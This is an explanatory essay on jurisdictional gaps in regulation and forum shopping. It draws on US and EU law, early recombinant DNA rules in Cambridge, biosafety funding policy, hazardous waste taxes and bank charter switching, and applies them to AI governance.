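# Jurisdictional gaps in AI governance between EU, national and US state rules, and where risky activity moves

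## How regulatory power is divided, and how gaps arise

A jurisdictional gap is an activity that no authority has both the legal power and the practical ability to supervise, because a constitution or treaty splits power among several governments. Power over artificial intelligence (AI) is split in this way. In the European Union (EU), EU bodies and national governments share enforcement of the AI Act. In the United States, California and New York have laws on the developers of the most capable models, but Congress has passed no general AI statute. A company that trains a model in one place, has its headquarters in another and sells worldwide may answer to several of these authorities, to only one, or, for some of its activities, to none.

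Long before AI, banks, drug makers, carmakers and genetic engineers worked under divided authority, and some could choose the place, legal form or authority with lighter rules or enforcement. Lawyers call this forum shopping, a term that first meant picking a favourable court. How easily a firm can do it depends on the jurisdictional hook, the fact that brings an activity under a law. The hook may be where the activity happens, where the firm has its legal home, where it sells the product, or who funds the work. For example, a safety rule for every laboratory in Ohio applies because of location. If the same rule were only a condition of federal research grants, a privately funded laboratory in Ohio could ignore it.

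### Federal and state power in the United States

US states have a general power to govern for the health, safety and welfare of their residents, which courts call the police power. Congress must instead rely on a specific power in the Constitution, which in economic matters is usually the power to regulate commerce among the states. A state legislature can therefore regulate a new technology without specific authorization, and states often act first.

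Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, describes three forms. In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a given matter. Courts infer field preemption, without such a provision, when federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive that it leaves states no room, or when the federal interest dominates. The Supreme Court has found such fields in nuclear safety, alien registration and locomotive equipment, among others. Within them, even state rules that merely supplement federal ones are preempted. This is true even where the federal standard is laxer, as the Court held in a 1947 case about grain warehouses. Conflict preemption applies when a firm cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve.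 The Court has found compliance impossible even where the firm could have obeyed both laws by taking its product off the market.

The limits of a field reserved for federal regulation can depend on why a state passed its law. States may not regulate nuclear plants for radiation safety, but the Supreme Court upheld a California statute that made new plants conditional on adequate storage facilities, because the state had a rationale other than safety. Judges also sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace states' police powers, but they apply this presumption unevenly. The Congressional Research Service's *State Actions to Lower Drug Prices* (2026) cites three justices who reaffirmed it in 2026 and a 2016 majority that seemed to drop it for express preemption. Firms and state officials may therefore be unable to tell for certain in advance which government has authority.

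Congress can also leave states some authority. A federal floor is a minimum standard that states may exceed, as under the hazardous waste statute, while a federal ceiling bars them from demanding more. Pesticide law combines the two. A state may restrict the sale or use of a federally registered pesticide, but it may not require a label that adds to or differs from the federal one. Savings clauses, which preserve state law, protect it only partly. In 2000 the Court held that a federal car safety statute impliedly preempted certain lawsuits, even though the statute's savings clause had excluded them from its express preemption.

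Ceilings and occupied fields are the features that can open a gap, because they stop states from stepping in when the federal agency does little. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reviews a century of new technologies and finds that Congress does not typically preempt state law without putting a federal rule in place, and rarely preempts an entire policy area. Airlines come closest to an exception, because a 1978 law both reduced federal regulation and barred states from regulating rates, routes and services. For food labels, Congress wrote the rules itself and let states enforce but not change them.

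Only Congress, or an agency it has authorised, can preempt state laws. A president's dislike of those laws is not enough. The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* makes this argument against the December 2025 executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

### State laws with effects elsewhere

Even where Congress has not legislated, the Constitution limits how far state laws can reach. The commerce clause gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and the Supreme Court has long read it as also barring state laws that unduly restrict trade between states. This implied ban is called the dormant commerce clause because it applies when Congress is silent, or dormant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law*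 (2023), courts generally strike down laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses. A law that treats everyone alike survives unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" relative to its local benefits, a test called *Pike* balancing after the case that set it out.

Some courts had recognised a further limit, extraterritoriality, under which a state may not control commerce that takes place wholly outside its borders. Read broadly, that would have threatened any state rule about how firms elsewhere make the things they sell in the state. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the broad reading in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of whole pork from breeding pigs kept so tightly that they could not lie down, stand up or turn around, or from the offspring of those pigs. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the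 cost fell on farmers in other states. The producers conceded that the law did not favour Californian farmers, but asked for an "almost per se" rule against state laws whose practical effect is to control commerce elsewhere. No justice agreed. The majority reasoned that virtually every state law affects other states, and that the older cases the producers relied on had all involved protectionism.

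The justices split on *Pike* balancing. Five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce, and six thought courts could weigh such a burden against a state's moral and health interests. The producers needed a majority that held both views, but only four justices did.

After *Ross*, a state that regulates sales within its borders can control much of how goods are produced elsewhere, provided its law does not discriminate against out-of-state businesses. The justices did not settle what happens when two states' demands conflict, and they did not give states unlimited power over prices. Minnesota had limited price increases on generic drugs, and it conceded that it would penalise a Colorado manufacturer for a sale to a New Jersey distributor if the drugs ended up in Minnesota. In *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025),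 the Eighth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction against that law, holding that a state may not control prices in wholly out-of-state transactions even if it does not discriminate. The same year, a federal district court in Illinois refused to block that state's law against drug price-gouging, so for now the limit depends partly on which court hears the case.

Online services raise a further difficulty because a website that cannot tell where its readers are must obey the strictest state's law everywhere. A federal court once struck down a New York statute on online adult content for that reason. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, ties the validity of state internet laws partly to whether a service can reliably locate its users. The Harvard Law Review essay goes further, arguing that AI companies can now tailor their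 products to each state, so differing laws burden them little. It relies mainly on a 2025 Supreme Court decision about age checks for pornography sites, but that was a free-speech case, so the essay applies it to the commerce clause by analogy. The argument also fits services better than development, because a company can switch off a feature for Texans but would have to train a second model to give them one trained differently.

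### Conferred powers in the European Union

Like the US Congress, and unlike a US state, the EU has only the powers given to it. Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), it may act only within the powers its member states have conferred on it, and they keep all others. Most of its rules for products and technology, including most of the AI Act, rest on its power to align national laws so that goods, services, people and capital can move freely within the internal market. That power is limited. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a directive against tobacco advertising, holding that the treaties gave the EU no general power to regulate markets. Valid EU law overrides conflicting national law. Some EU laws set minimum standards that member states may exceed, while others harmonise fully and leave member states no room to add requirements.

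Article 4(2) TEU leaves national security largely outside the reach of EU law, stating that it "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". When an intelligence service uses a technology, its own government may therefore be the only possible supervisor. However, in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) the Court of Justice held that EU privacy law still applied when governments ordered telecoms companies to retain customers' data for security purposes. It would not apply to what the security services did directly, without placing duties on the companies. Having an intelligence service as a customer does not by itself exempt a private firm from EU law.

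National officials enforce much of what the EU enacts, so a firm active across the Union could in principle face 27 national regulators. EU law has two ways to prevent this. In data protection, the regulator in the country where the firm has its main establishment acts as lead authority and handles the firm's cross-border cases for the whole EU. In banking, a licence from one member state lets a bank operate in all the others (passporting). Both arrangements depend on where the firm is legally based, which gives it some reason to consider the regulator when choosing a location. The American problem after *Ross* looks rather different, because a firm with national sales may have more state regulators than it wants and would escape few of them by moving its headquarters.

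### What a gap looks like, and how activity moves

Four kinds of regulatory gap could arise in an invented federation of provinces where a company sells a bedside lamp whose flicker is supposed to put people to sleep. First, there may be no rule on the flicker, because medical law covers only instruments that touch the body, electrical law covers only shocks and fires, and a federal lighting statute stops the provinces from legislating on it themselves. Second, the legislature may have capped the flicker rate without naming an agency to check it. Third, an agency may have the power to enforce the cap but only two inspectors and no right to see the maker's test results, while the national laboratory that could do the tests has no mandate. Fourth, jurisdiction may be in dispute. The federal health agency considers the lamp a consumer good and leaves it to the provinces, which consider it a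 medical device and leave it to the agency, and the lamp stays on sale while a court decides.

A search of the statutes will find only the first of these. Thin staffing creates a jurisdictional gap only when the division of powers also contributes, for example by keeping the better-equipped authority out, since a unitary state can understaff its regulators too.

Suppose one province bans the flicker. The maker can move the activity to another place by running its sleep trials across the provincial border. It can change only its legal home, by registering the company in a province with a more lenient authority and leaving its workshop and staff where they are. It can put the same lamp in another legal category by selling it as party lighting. Or it can give up, and hobby clubs can start building lamps from published plans, which moves the activity to another kind of actor that a rule for manufacturers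 doesn't cover.

A firm can change its legal category without moving anything physical, so the change is hard to see from outside. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) sorts such conduct under the AI Act by whether a firm ends up outside the law's scope, inside one of its exemptions, or in a category with lighter duties. Its older examples include a 2001 Chrysler designed to count as a light truck instead of a passenger car, and Japanese whaling under an exemption for scientific research. The paper uses historical cases because there was little documentation of such behaviour under the AI Act itself, so its claims about AI companies are hypotheses. Relocation is easier to see, but it may have nothing to do with the rule, since firms also move for taxes, staff and electricity.

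### Rival predictions about competing governments

The most pessimistic prediction is a race to the bottom, in which each government relaxes its rules a little for fear of losing firms, the others follow, and all end up with weaker standards than any of them wanted. William Cary made the classic charge in 1974 against Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that competition between states should improve the law, because investors would pay less for shares in companies whose state let managers cheat them.

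An older, more optimistic theory underlies Winter's reply. Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that people choose among towns by their taxes and services, and so end up with local policies close to what they want. His model assumes that people can move, that they know what each town offers, and that one town's choices do not affect its neighbours. The last assumption matters most for dangerous technology. A town has good reason to weigh a laboratory's jobs against its safety risks if an accident could hurt only that town, but less reason if the harm could cross borders, because the town would keep the jobs while others bore part of the harm. It follows that power belongs at the most local level that can manage an issue and bears the full effects of its own policy, which is the economic rule of thumb that Fu and Phillips-Robins report.

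Standards can also rise, a pattern the political scientist David Vogel named the California effect after that state's vehicle emission rules. California issued the first US limits in the early 1960s. The industry fought them, then argued that California was a special case, and asked for national standards only once New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own rules. When Congress overrode state rules in 1967, it allowed only California to seek a waiver, and carmakers came to accept two standards. Justice Kavanaugh described the same effect less favorably in *Ross*, writing that pork producers had little choice but to comply because California's market is so large.

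Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules to other markets the Brussels effect. A firm that needs its European customers, and finds it costly to make two versions of a product, applies the European rule everywhere. Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C charging is the usual example.

These predictions conflict less than they seem to, because they assume rules that apply to firms on different grounds. A rule that applies to a firm because it works or has its legal home in a jurisdiction gives it a reason to leave, so governments that depend on such rules have reason to fear a race to the bottom. A rule that applies to sales in a jurisdiction still binds a firm that moves away, unless the firm gives up its customers there. Even then, the rule spreads to other jurisdictions only if firms prefer offering one product to offering several. The more easily an AI company can tailor its product to each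 state, the safer a state law is from the dormant commerce clause, and the less reason the company has to extend that law's protections to people elsewhere.

### A game between regulators and firms

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model these pressures as a game in which governments and companies take turns responding to each other. The government first decides whether to regulate AI. If it does, companies choose to comply or evade. If they evade, the regulator either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for instance by extending its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. Companies can then still withdraw from the market. A firm is more likely to comply when evasion would cost it more than compliance, or when it fears that evasion will bring a harsher rule.

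The regulatory game within one jurisdiction can end in no regulation, compliance, partial evasion, or withdrawal, as when Google left China over its censorship laws. Jurisdictional gaps fall under partial evasion, where some firms obey, others do not, and the government lacks the technical capacity or political will to close the loophole, particularly when it would need help from another jurisdiction.

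The sequence describes one round and does not require the first rule to be narrow. But legislatures often start with a narrow rule, watch where the activity goes, and write the next rule to follow it. The model extends easily to that case, where a firm that expects another round has a reason to behave well in the current one.

When many governments regulate at once, the authors see four possible results: separate regimes that tolerate some evasion, harmonisation by agreement, one power's rules imposed on everyone, or a split into closed national markets. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), the journal article on the same theme, describes the underlying choice as a trade-off between tolerating differences, which lets firms exploit them (regulatory arbitrage), and insisting on one's own rules, which leads to fragmentation. The three authors expect considerable fragmentation, with cooperation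 where it is beneficial, and they think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term. Part of their evidence is that Apple and Meta delayed or withheld AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. That fits the prediction, though a delay can also be a bargaining move or the time that compliance takes.

The model treats each government as a single player, but a system with divided powers does not behave like one. If firms evade a Californian rule, California can extend the rule only as far as the dormant commerce clause allows, and Congress can remove that option entirely. If firms evade an EU rule, officials in Brussels may see the problem while a single national authority is responsible for the case, and neither can act if the activity moves into a member state's own security services.

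## Genetic engineering and hazardous waste, 1970s to 1990s

American governments faced the problem of divided authority in the 1970s, when scientists learned to insert DNA from one organism into another. In 1975 biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss the hazards of this technique, known as recombinant DNA. The following year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, issued safety guidelines. NIH had no general power to regulate laboratories, so it made the guidelines a condition of its grants. Companies doing the same experiments with their own money did not have to follow them.

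### How Cambridge covered private laboratories

Also in 1976, Harvard University planned to renovate a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for viral and genetic research at a higher biosafety level. Some of Harvard's own biologists raised concerns, according to the local newspaper Cambridge Day, and the city held public hearings in June. Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted to ban recombinant DNA research outright. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, the city council imposed a three-month moratorium, later extended it by four months, and appointed a board of citizens to study the question.

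The board recommended that the city allow the research under the NIH guidelines, with some additions, and the council agreed unanimously in February 1977. *City Council Approves DNA Research*, a news report on the vote, sets out the main terms. Scientists could do experiments that needed containment no higher than P3, the second-highest of four levels. A new five-member Cambridge Biohazards Committee would oversee the work. The council also required any institution "proposing to use the recombinant DNA technology" to provide a safety manual and train all laboratory staff.

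That wording made the rules depend on where the work was done instead of who funded it, so a company could avoid the ordinance only by working somewhere else. David Clem, a councillor at the time, told Boston's GBH News that the city had simply held privately funded work to the standards NIH set for its grantees (*Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production*, 2026).

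Berkeley and San Diego, like Cambridge, sought to regulate recombinant DNA research at their universities, according to the National Library of Medicine. After its friction with Cambridge, Harvard pressed Congress for federal control of the standards. Congress debated legislation but never passed it, so the cities kept their powers.

In April 1981 the council extended its rules, this time mainly targeting private manufacturers. The new requirements included annual inspections of large-scale plants, health checks for employees and advance warning of riskier research, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. The ordinance has lasted, and its 1993 version, reproduced in the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology*, applies to "all use" of recombinant DNA in the city.

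### Whether the rules attracted Biogen

Several biotechnology companies chose Cambridge over towns without such rules, contrary to what a race to the bottom would predict. Biogen, which became one of the largest, announced in autumn 1980 that it planned to locate there and opened its laboratory in 1982. Genetics Institute, another early company, bought an old warehouse in the city and developed drugs for cancer and haemophilia there. Cambridge is now at the centre of the densest biotechnology cluster in the world.

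Some historians argue that the ordinance itself helped the biotechnology industry. *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) calls it the most restrictive biosafety ordinance in the country and argues that it created an unexpectedly friendly environment for business, which then anchored the industry. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) likewise argues that local rules around Boston enabled commercial biotechnology. According to MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, the rules helped because laboratories are expensive to build, and lenders and developers wanted some assurance that a city would not shut them down.

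People who were there remember it the same way. Phillip Sharp, a co-founder of Biogen, told GBH News that the settled guidelines "took away a lot of uncertainty", and Clem agreed. But both men spoke roughly fifty years after the events, and Clem had since become the largest developer of biotechnology research property east of the Mississippi, according to The Metropole's *David Clem* (2023). Jonathan King, an MIT biologist who called for regulation in 1976 and still wishes the rules had been stronger, observes that they did not stop his colleagues from becoming millionaires and billionaires. His testimony carries more weight on this point because he had no reason to flatter the industry.

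The 1977 ordinance had been in force for more than three years when Biogen chose Cambridge, so its terms could have influenced the decision, but the council passed the 1981 ordinance only after Biogen's announcement. Biogen had said only that it would be happy to follow the NIH guidelines, and it could still have changed its plans when the city added inspections and health checks. It came anyway, which is fairly good evidence that the extra requirements did not deter it.

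Cambridge can be roughly compared with its neighbours. *From Controversy to Cure*, a history of the local industry, describes the atmosphere around DNA research in Boston and Somerville as emotionally charged into the early 1980s. But Gabriel Schmergel of Genetics Institute recalled that Cambridge "was willing to put out the welcome mat". A company that moved from Cambridge to either city would therefore have left known rules for a place where DNA research was still politically disputed.

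Gizmodo reports that Tom Maniatis, then a young assistant professor at Harvard, moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor in New York because of the controversy. He left while Cambridge was still deciding what to allow. One scientist's move proves little, but it fits the idea that an undecided city was harder to work in than a strict one.

This evidence does not show that the ordinance brought the industry to the area. Harvard and MIT were already there, Sharp taught at MIT, and companies had come to value being close to universities and to one another. Feldman and Lowe present their work as an interpretative history, which can make a causal explanation plausible but cannot establish where Biogen would have gone without the ordinance. It is safer to conclude that Cambridge's strict but settled rules did not drive firms out, and may have helped the city compete with neighbours that had not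 yet settled their own.

### Privately funded biological research today

Federal policy on dangerous biological research still depends largely on whether the research is federally funded. A 2024 oversight policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order concerned "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could have serious consequences for society by making a pathogen or toxin more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment. It also gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" such research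 done without federal money, and to propose legislation for any powers they lacked.

The replacement came in July 2026, more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and requires an independent body to review any project that might qualify as such. Privately funded research falls into two groups, depending on where it happens.

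An institution that receives any federal money for life sciences must screen all its research, whoever pays for it, and report privately funded cases to its main federal funder once a year. It can lose its funding for up to five years if it fails to do so. But the ban covers only federally funded work. For a dangerous project with private money, the policy requires a report but only encourages the institution to have procedures for stopping the project. The 2025 order may go further, because it calls for grant recipients to certify that they do not "operate, participate in, or fund" certain dangerous research. It is unclear whether this covers work inside the United States or only abroad, and the July policy's list of required grant terms does not include the certification.

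Under the policy, an institution that receives no federal life-science funding does not even have to report. Officials "strongly" encourage it to adopt equivalent oversight and warn that failure to do so may affect its eligibility for future federal funding, which is a weak threat to a company that has never wanted a grant. In a footnote, the U.S. government acknowledges that it needs further legislation to stop all such research by US entities. In the same footnote, more than eight months after the deadline for a strategy, it left an interagency working group to explore the options.

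Some other laws still apply to these laboratories. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates the possession of listed pathogens and toxins regardless of funding, and the July policy leaves it in place. A city or state can also regulate work within its borders, as Cambridge does. The gap is widest for a privately funded laboratory that modifies an unlisted organism in a place with no local rule. Local governments could legally fill this gap, but each would need its own experts and inspectors, and a pathogen that escaped from a laboratory in the next state could still reach their residents. The ban also does not cover purely computational research, even when it produces designs for new biological agents, unless a foreign country or institution on the government's list of concern takes part.

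NIH's planned replacement for the recombinant DNA guidelines repeats the pattern. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the guidelines to biohazards generally, including unmodified pathogens. It would apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, including projects that NIH does not fund. NIH asked the public how it might encourage other institutions to comply voluntarily, whereas Cambridge made compliance with the recombinant DNA guidelines compulsory in 1977.

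Officials have also tried to use grant money to influence the companies that make synthetic DNA. Under a policy of 5 November 2026, researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which have to check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. The rules take full effect in October 2027. They give a supplier that wants university customers a reason to comply even if it receives no grants itself. But, as the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a supplier that sells only to private buyers has little reason to bear the cost. Private laboratories and individuals may still buy from it. Bills to improve the security of DNA synthesis were before both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants lawmakers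 to merge them into one that covers every supplier.

### Waste that states could not refuse

State governments had nearly the opposite problem with hazardous waste. They had clear power over what happened at their disposal sites, but could not keep out waste from other states. New Jersey had tried to save its remaining landfill space by banning most out-of-state waste. In *City of Philadelphia v. New Jersey* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ban 7–2 under the dormant commerce clause.

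New Jersey compared its law to a quarantine, which states may impose on dangerous goods. The majority rejected the comparison because the state admitted that imported waste was no different from its own, which it still buried in the same landfills. The law excluded waste because of its origin rather than any greater danger, and it placed the whole burden of conserving the state's landfills on outsiders. Justice Rehnquist dissented, joined by Chief Justice Burger. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Voids New Jersey Ban on Waste Importation* explains that they thought a state should be able to refuse goods that are dangerous to dispose of, just as it can refuse goods that are dangerous to move.

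The case concerned landfills, but its reasoning also applies to hazardous waste. A state that wanted less hazardous waste could no longer ban shipments from other states, but it could still tax disposal, and many states did. They had a motive, since the community around a disposal site bears the environmental harm, while the factory that made the waste, and its jobs, may be in another state.

In *NIMBY Taxes Matter*, a working paper later published in 1999, the economist Arik Levinson (1997) studied whether these taxes changed where the waste went. He combined federal data from the Toxics Release Inventory, in which factories report their toxic waste, with federal records of interstate shipments under the hazardous waste statute. He compared these with each state's disposal taxes, disposal capacity and other characteristics over several years.

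The states that imposed taxes tended to have large disposal sites and large waste imports, so high taxes and heavy inflows often went together, even if each tax was keeping some waste away. Because a simple comparison of states would have misled him, Levinson used four methods to separate the effect of the tax from the conditions that had led a state to adopt it. They included a natural experiment and fixed-effects models, which remove the influence of whatever stays constant about a state, such as its geography.

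He estimated the tax elasticity of shipments, which is the percentage change in waste sent to a state when its tax rises by one percent. The taxes deterred interstate shipments, and the effect was both statistically and economically significant. Because the taxing states were the main destinations, the taxes also spread disposal more widely across the country. But Chunsuttiwat (2021) maps shipments between counties in 2015 and finds that waste still flowed from many places to far fewer destinations.

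Moving waste in this way does not necessarily leave the country better off. Levinson shows that local environmental taxes can be inefficient, and that the size of the inefficiency depends on how strongly polluters respond to them. A state whose tax drives waste elsewhere benefits, and it has little reason to consider the harm to the state that receives the waste. If shipments respond strongly, each state may set its tax higher than is best for the country as a whole. States would then be competing to repel an activity, the reverse of a race to the bottom.

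A change in shipments also does not show that factories moved, since a factory can send its waste to a different state without relocating its workers or machinery. *The Missing Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson, 2000) examined employment in the industries that generate hazardous waste, and noted that most earlier research had found that differences between jurisdictions in the strictness of environmental rules had negligible economic effects.

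### Why the laboratories stayed and the waste moved

The difficulty of moving elsewhere explains more of the difference between the two cases than the strictness of the rules does. Waste could go to any suitable site, and many states had one, so a modest tax could redirect it. Biogen needed molecular biologists, whom it could find in Cambridge. It also needed permission that would last as long as its building, so a stable rule was useful to it even if the rule was demanding.

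A laboratory can avoid a rule that depends on funding without moving, by changing its source of money. For a university department that relies on federal grants, finding other money may be harder than moving to another city. A company with private investors may avoid the rule at no expense, and federal policy on gain-of-function research still reaches privately funded laboratories least.

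## Banks that could choose their supervisor, 1990s to 2010

An American bank, like a laboratory, could change the rules it faced without moving. It needed only a new charter, the licence under which it operates, to replace its supervisor. Because American bank examiners grade banks on a common scale, economists have been able to measure how much it matters which supervisor a bank has.

### Charters and fees

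Since the National Bank Act of 1863, a bank has been able to choose between a national and a state charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks. A state-chartered bank answers to its state's banking department and to a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve, if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), if it has not. Thrifts, which are savings banks that specialise in home loans, could also take a federal charter. Before the reforms of 2010, a separate agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), supervised those that did.

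The OCC, the OTS and the state departments were funded by fees from the banks they supervised. State fees rise with a bank's assets, so a department that lost a large bank lost a good part of its budget. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge nothing for their examinations. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) reports that charters once differed considerably in what they let banks do, but that most of those differences have disappeared. Many observers now think that banks choose mainly by the cost of supervision and by how accessible they expect the regulator to be, and state departments often advertise their accessibility. Even the largest banks switched charters. JPMorgan Chase moved its lead bank from a national to a state charter and back between 1996 and 2010.

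Defenders of the system apply Tiebout's argument about towns to bank regulators, saying that agencies that compete for banks have a reason to drop useless rules. But Arthur Burns, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned in 1974 of a "competition for laxity". The OCC still takes the defenders' view. Its *Preemption Determination* (2026) describes a system that Congress designed so that each bank could pick the charter that "best fits its business needs".

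### The 2004 rule and *Watters v. Wachovia*

In the late 1990s, states began to pass laws against predatory lending, meaning home loans on terms likely to end in default or use up the borrower's equity in the house. Thirty states had passed such laws by the end of 2007, according to *The Impact of State Anti-Predatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis*, by White, Reid and colleagues. The laws typically limited fees and penalties on expensive loans, and some required lenders to check that the borrower could repay.

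In 2004 the OCC issued a rule that freed national banks from state laws that obstructed, impaired or placed conditions on their power to lend against property. In place of those laws, the OCC barred loans based mainly on what the house would fetch in a foreclosure, without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. The OTS already took a similarly broad view of preemption for federal thrifts. A mortgage company with only a state licence still had to obey every state law, so the rules for a loan to the same customer could depend on the lender.

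Opponents argued that the OCC had exceeded its powers. In *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), the Supreme Court had said that federal law preempts a state law that prevents or significantly interferes with a national bank's exercise of its powers. That test requires a judgement about a particular law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Important National Bank Act (NBA) preemption case to be argued tomorrow* (2024) sets out the argument that the OCC instead displaced whole categories of law at once, which came close to field preemption.

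*Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007) extended the exemption to national banks' subsidiaries that were not themselves banks. Michigan required mortgage lenders to register with the state and let it inspect their records. Wachovia, a national bank, made its home loans through a subsidiary incorporated in North Carolina. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that Michigan could not supervise the subsidiary, because the OCC supervised a national bank's mortgage business whether the bank ran it directly or through a subsidiary. The dissenters objected that the subsidiary was not a national bank.

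After *Watters*, a state that saw abusive loans from such a lender could neither apply its own lending law nor send in its examiners. The OCC had the legal power to regulate and examine these lenders, so the statutes left no gap. Whether there was a jurisdictional gap in practice depended on how able and willing a single agency in Washington was to supervise mortgage lending in fifty states.

### Countrywide, Washington Mutual and AIG

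Countrywide Financial, then the largest US mortgage lender, is the best-known case of a firm changing its supervisor. The OCC and the Federal Reserve supervised it until 2007, when it became a thrift under the OTS. Agarwal and colleagues, citing the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, give two reasons for the change. The OCC had been examining Countrywide's property appraisals more closely, and the Federal Reserve had criticized option ARMs, adjustable-rate mortgages that let borrowers pay less than the monthly interest and add the rest to their debt.

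Countrywide moved from one pair of federal agencies to another federal agency, so the split between Washington and the states had little to do with it. A country without states could allow the same kind of forum shopping. The move is good evidence that a large lender would change supervisors to escape scrutiny, but only weak evidence that the change caused its losses, because Countrywide moved in the year the mortgage market began to fail, after it had already made many of its worst loans.

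Washington Mutual, the largest thrift under the OTS, had about $300 billion in assets. Its collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. A congressional investigation put much of the blame on delayed corrective action caused by inconsistent oversight by the OTS and the FDIC. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the professional association of state bank regulators, interpreted the case differently. In a March 2012 letter, it pointed out that the OTS alone had regulated the bank for most of its life (CSBS 2012). The FDIC had only backup authority, which its own board had restricted under the influence of the OCC and the OTS.

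American International Group (AIG), a giant insurer, comes closer to a true jurisdictional gap. Because AIG owned a small savings bank, the OTS supervised the whole group. State insurance commissioners supervised its American insurance companies. Its Financial Products unit, which was neither an insurer nor a bank, sold credit default swaps, contracts that promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage securities and other debt. Congress had largely exempted such contracts from federal market regulation in 2000. When the securities lost value in 2008, AIG's customers demanded collateral it could not raise, and the Federal Reserve had to rescue it.

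The OTS had authority over the group because AIG owned a thrift, but the thrift had almost nothing to do with the group's most dangerous business. The agency's experience was with savings banks and home loans, while the state commissioners, who knew AIG's insurance business, had no power over the derivatives unit. This split between legal power and practical ability does not explain everything that went wrong, because AIG's life insurers, which the state commissioners did supervise, also lost heavily by investing the cash they received for lending out securities.

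### Examiners who took turns at the same banks

These cases cannot show how much the supervisor matters in general, because a bank that picks a lenient supervisor may be riskier to begin with. Agarwal and colleagues (2014) avoided this problem by comparing each bank with itself under state and federal examiners. The Riegle Act of 1994 let these examiners alternate at state-chartered banks, every 12 months or every 18 months at smaller banks, to spare the banks two examinations a year. The comparison was possible because the order followed a calendar and the banks did not choose who examined them next.

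Both sets of examiners applied the same rules and rated banks on the same scale, called CAMELS after its six components, which include capital, management and earnings. Ratings run from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble). Only banks whose last rating was 1 or 2 took part in the rotation. The study covers examinations from 1996 to 2010 and excludes Federal Reserve members with assets of $10 billion or more.

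Federal examiners were clearly tougher than state examiners. They made 62 percent of all downgrades and 69 percent of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners partly reversed the federal decisions, making 55 percent of the upgrades. The average bank's rating therefore worsened after a federal visit and recovered somewhat after a state one. The gap was widest for the quality of management, the component that depends most on an examiner's judgement.

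Banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower profits while a federal agency was in charge, but their lending did not slow. Some of these changes began in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived. The paper interprets this as window-dressing, which would make the measured difference between the examiners smaller than the real one.

As CSBS objected in its letter responding to an earlier draft, a tougher grade is not always more accurate. The economists' main reply is that leniency went together with later trouble. A bank whose state examiners had been unusually generous compared with the federal ones was more likely to become a "problem bank", and a difference of one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) raised the likelihood by 40 percent. This evidence is not fully independent, because a problem bank is defined as one rated 4 or 5, so the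 same agencies' grades appear on both sides of the comparison. Actual failures are a better check. States with more bank failures did have a wider gap between the two sets of examiners, but this is a correlation between states, and a weak local economy could produce both.

CSBS also argued that the examiners were never really independent, because state and federal agencies discuss findings and often visit together. This objection is less damaging, because consultation should make the two sets of grades more alike, and the results were the same without the larger banks outside the Federal Reserve System, which the agencies examine jointly.

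The rotation itself seems to have weakened supervision. Before it began, these banks faced both examiners every year. Agarwal and colleagues compared them with similar national banks and thrifts, whose supervision had not changed, over the two years before and after the first rotation. The rotating banks received better ratings and reported fewer bad loans once federal examiners conducted only every other exam. They also had lower costs, so the change delivered some of the regulatory relief Congress wanted.

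### Why state examiners were lenient

The study offers only weak evidence that fees made state examiners more lenient. It had no data on the fees each state collected, so it used bank size as a proxy. State examiners were about 30 percent more lenient, relative to federal ones, towards a bank one standard deviation larger than average. Large banks pay more in fees, but they also employ more local people, are harder to understand and can more easily afford to switch charters.

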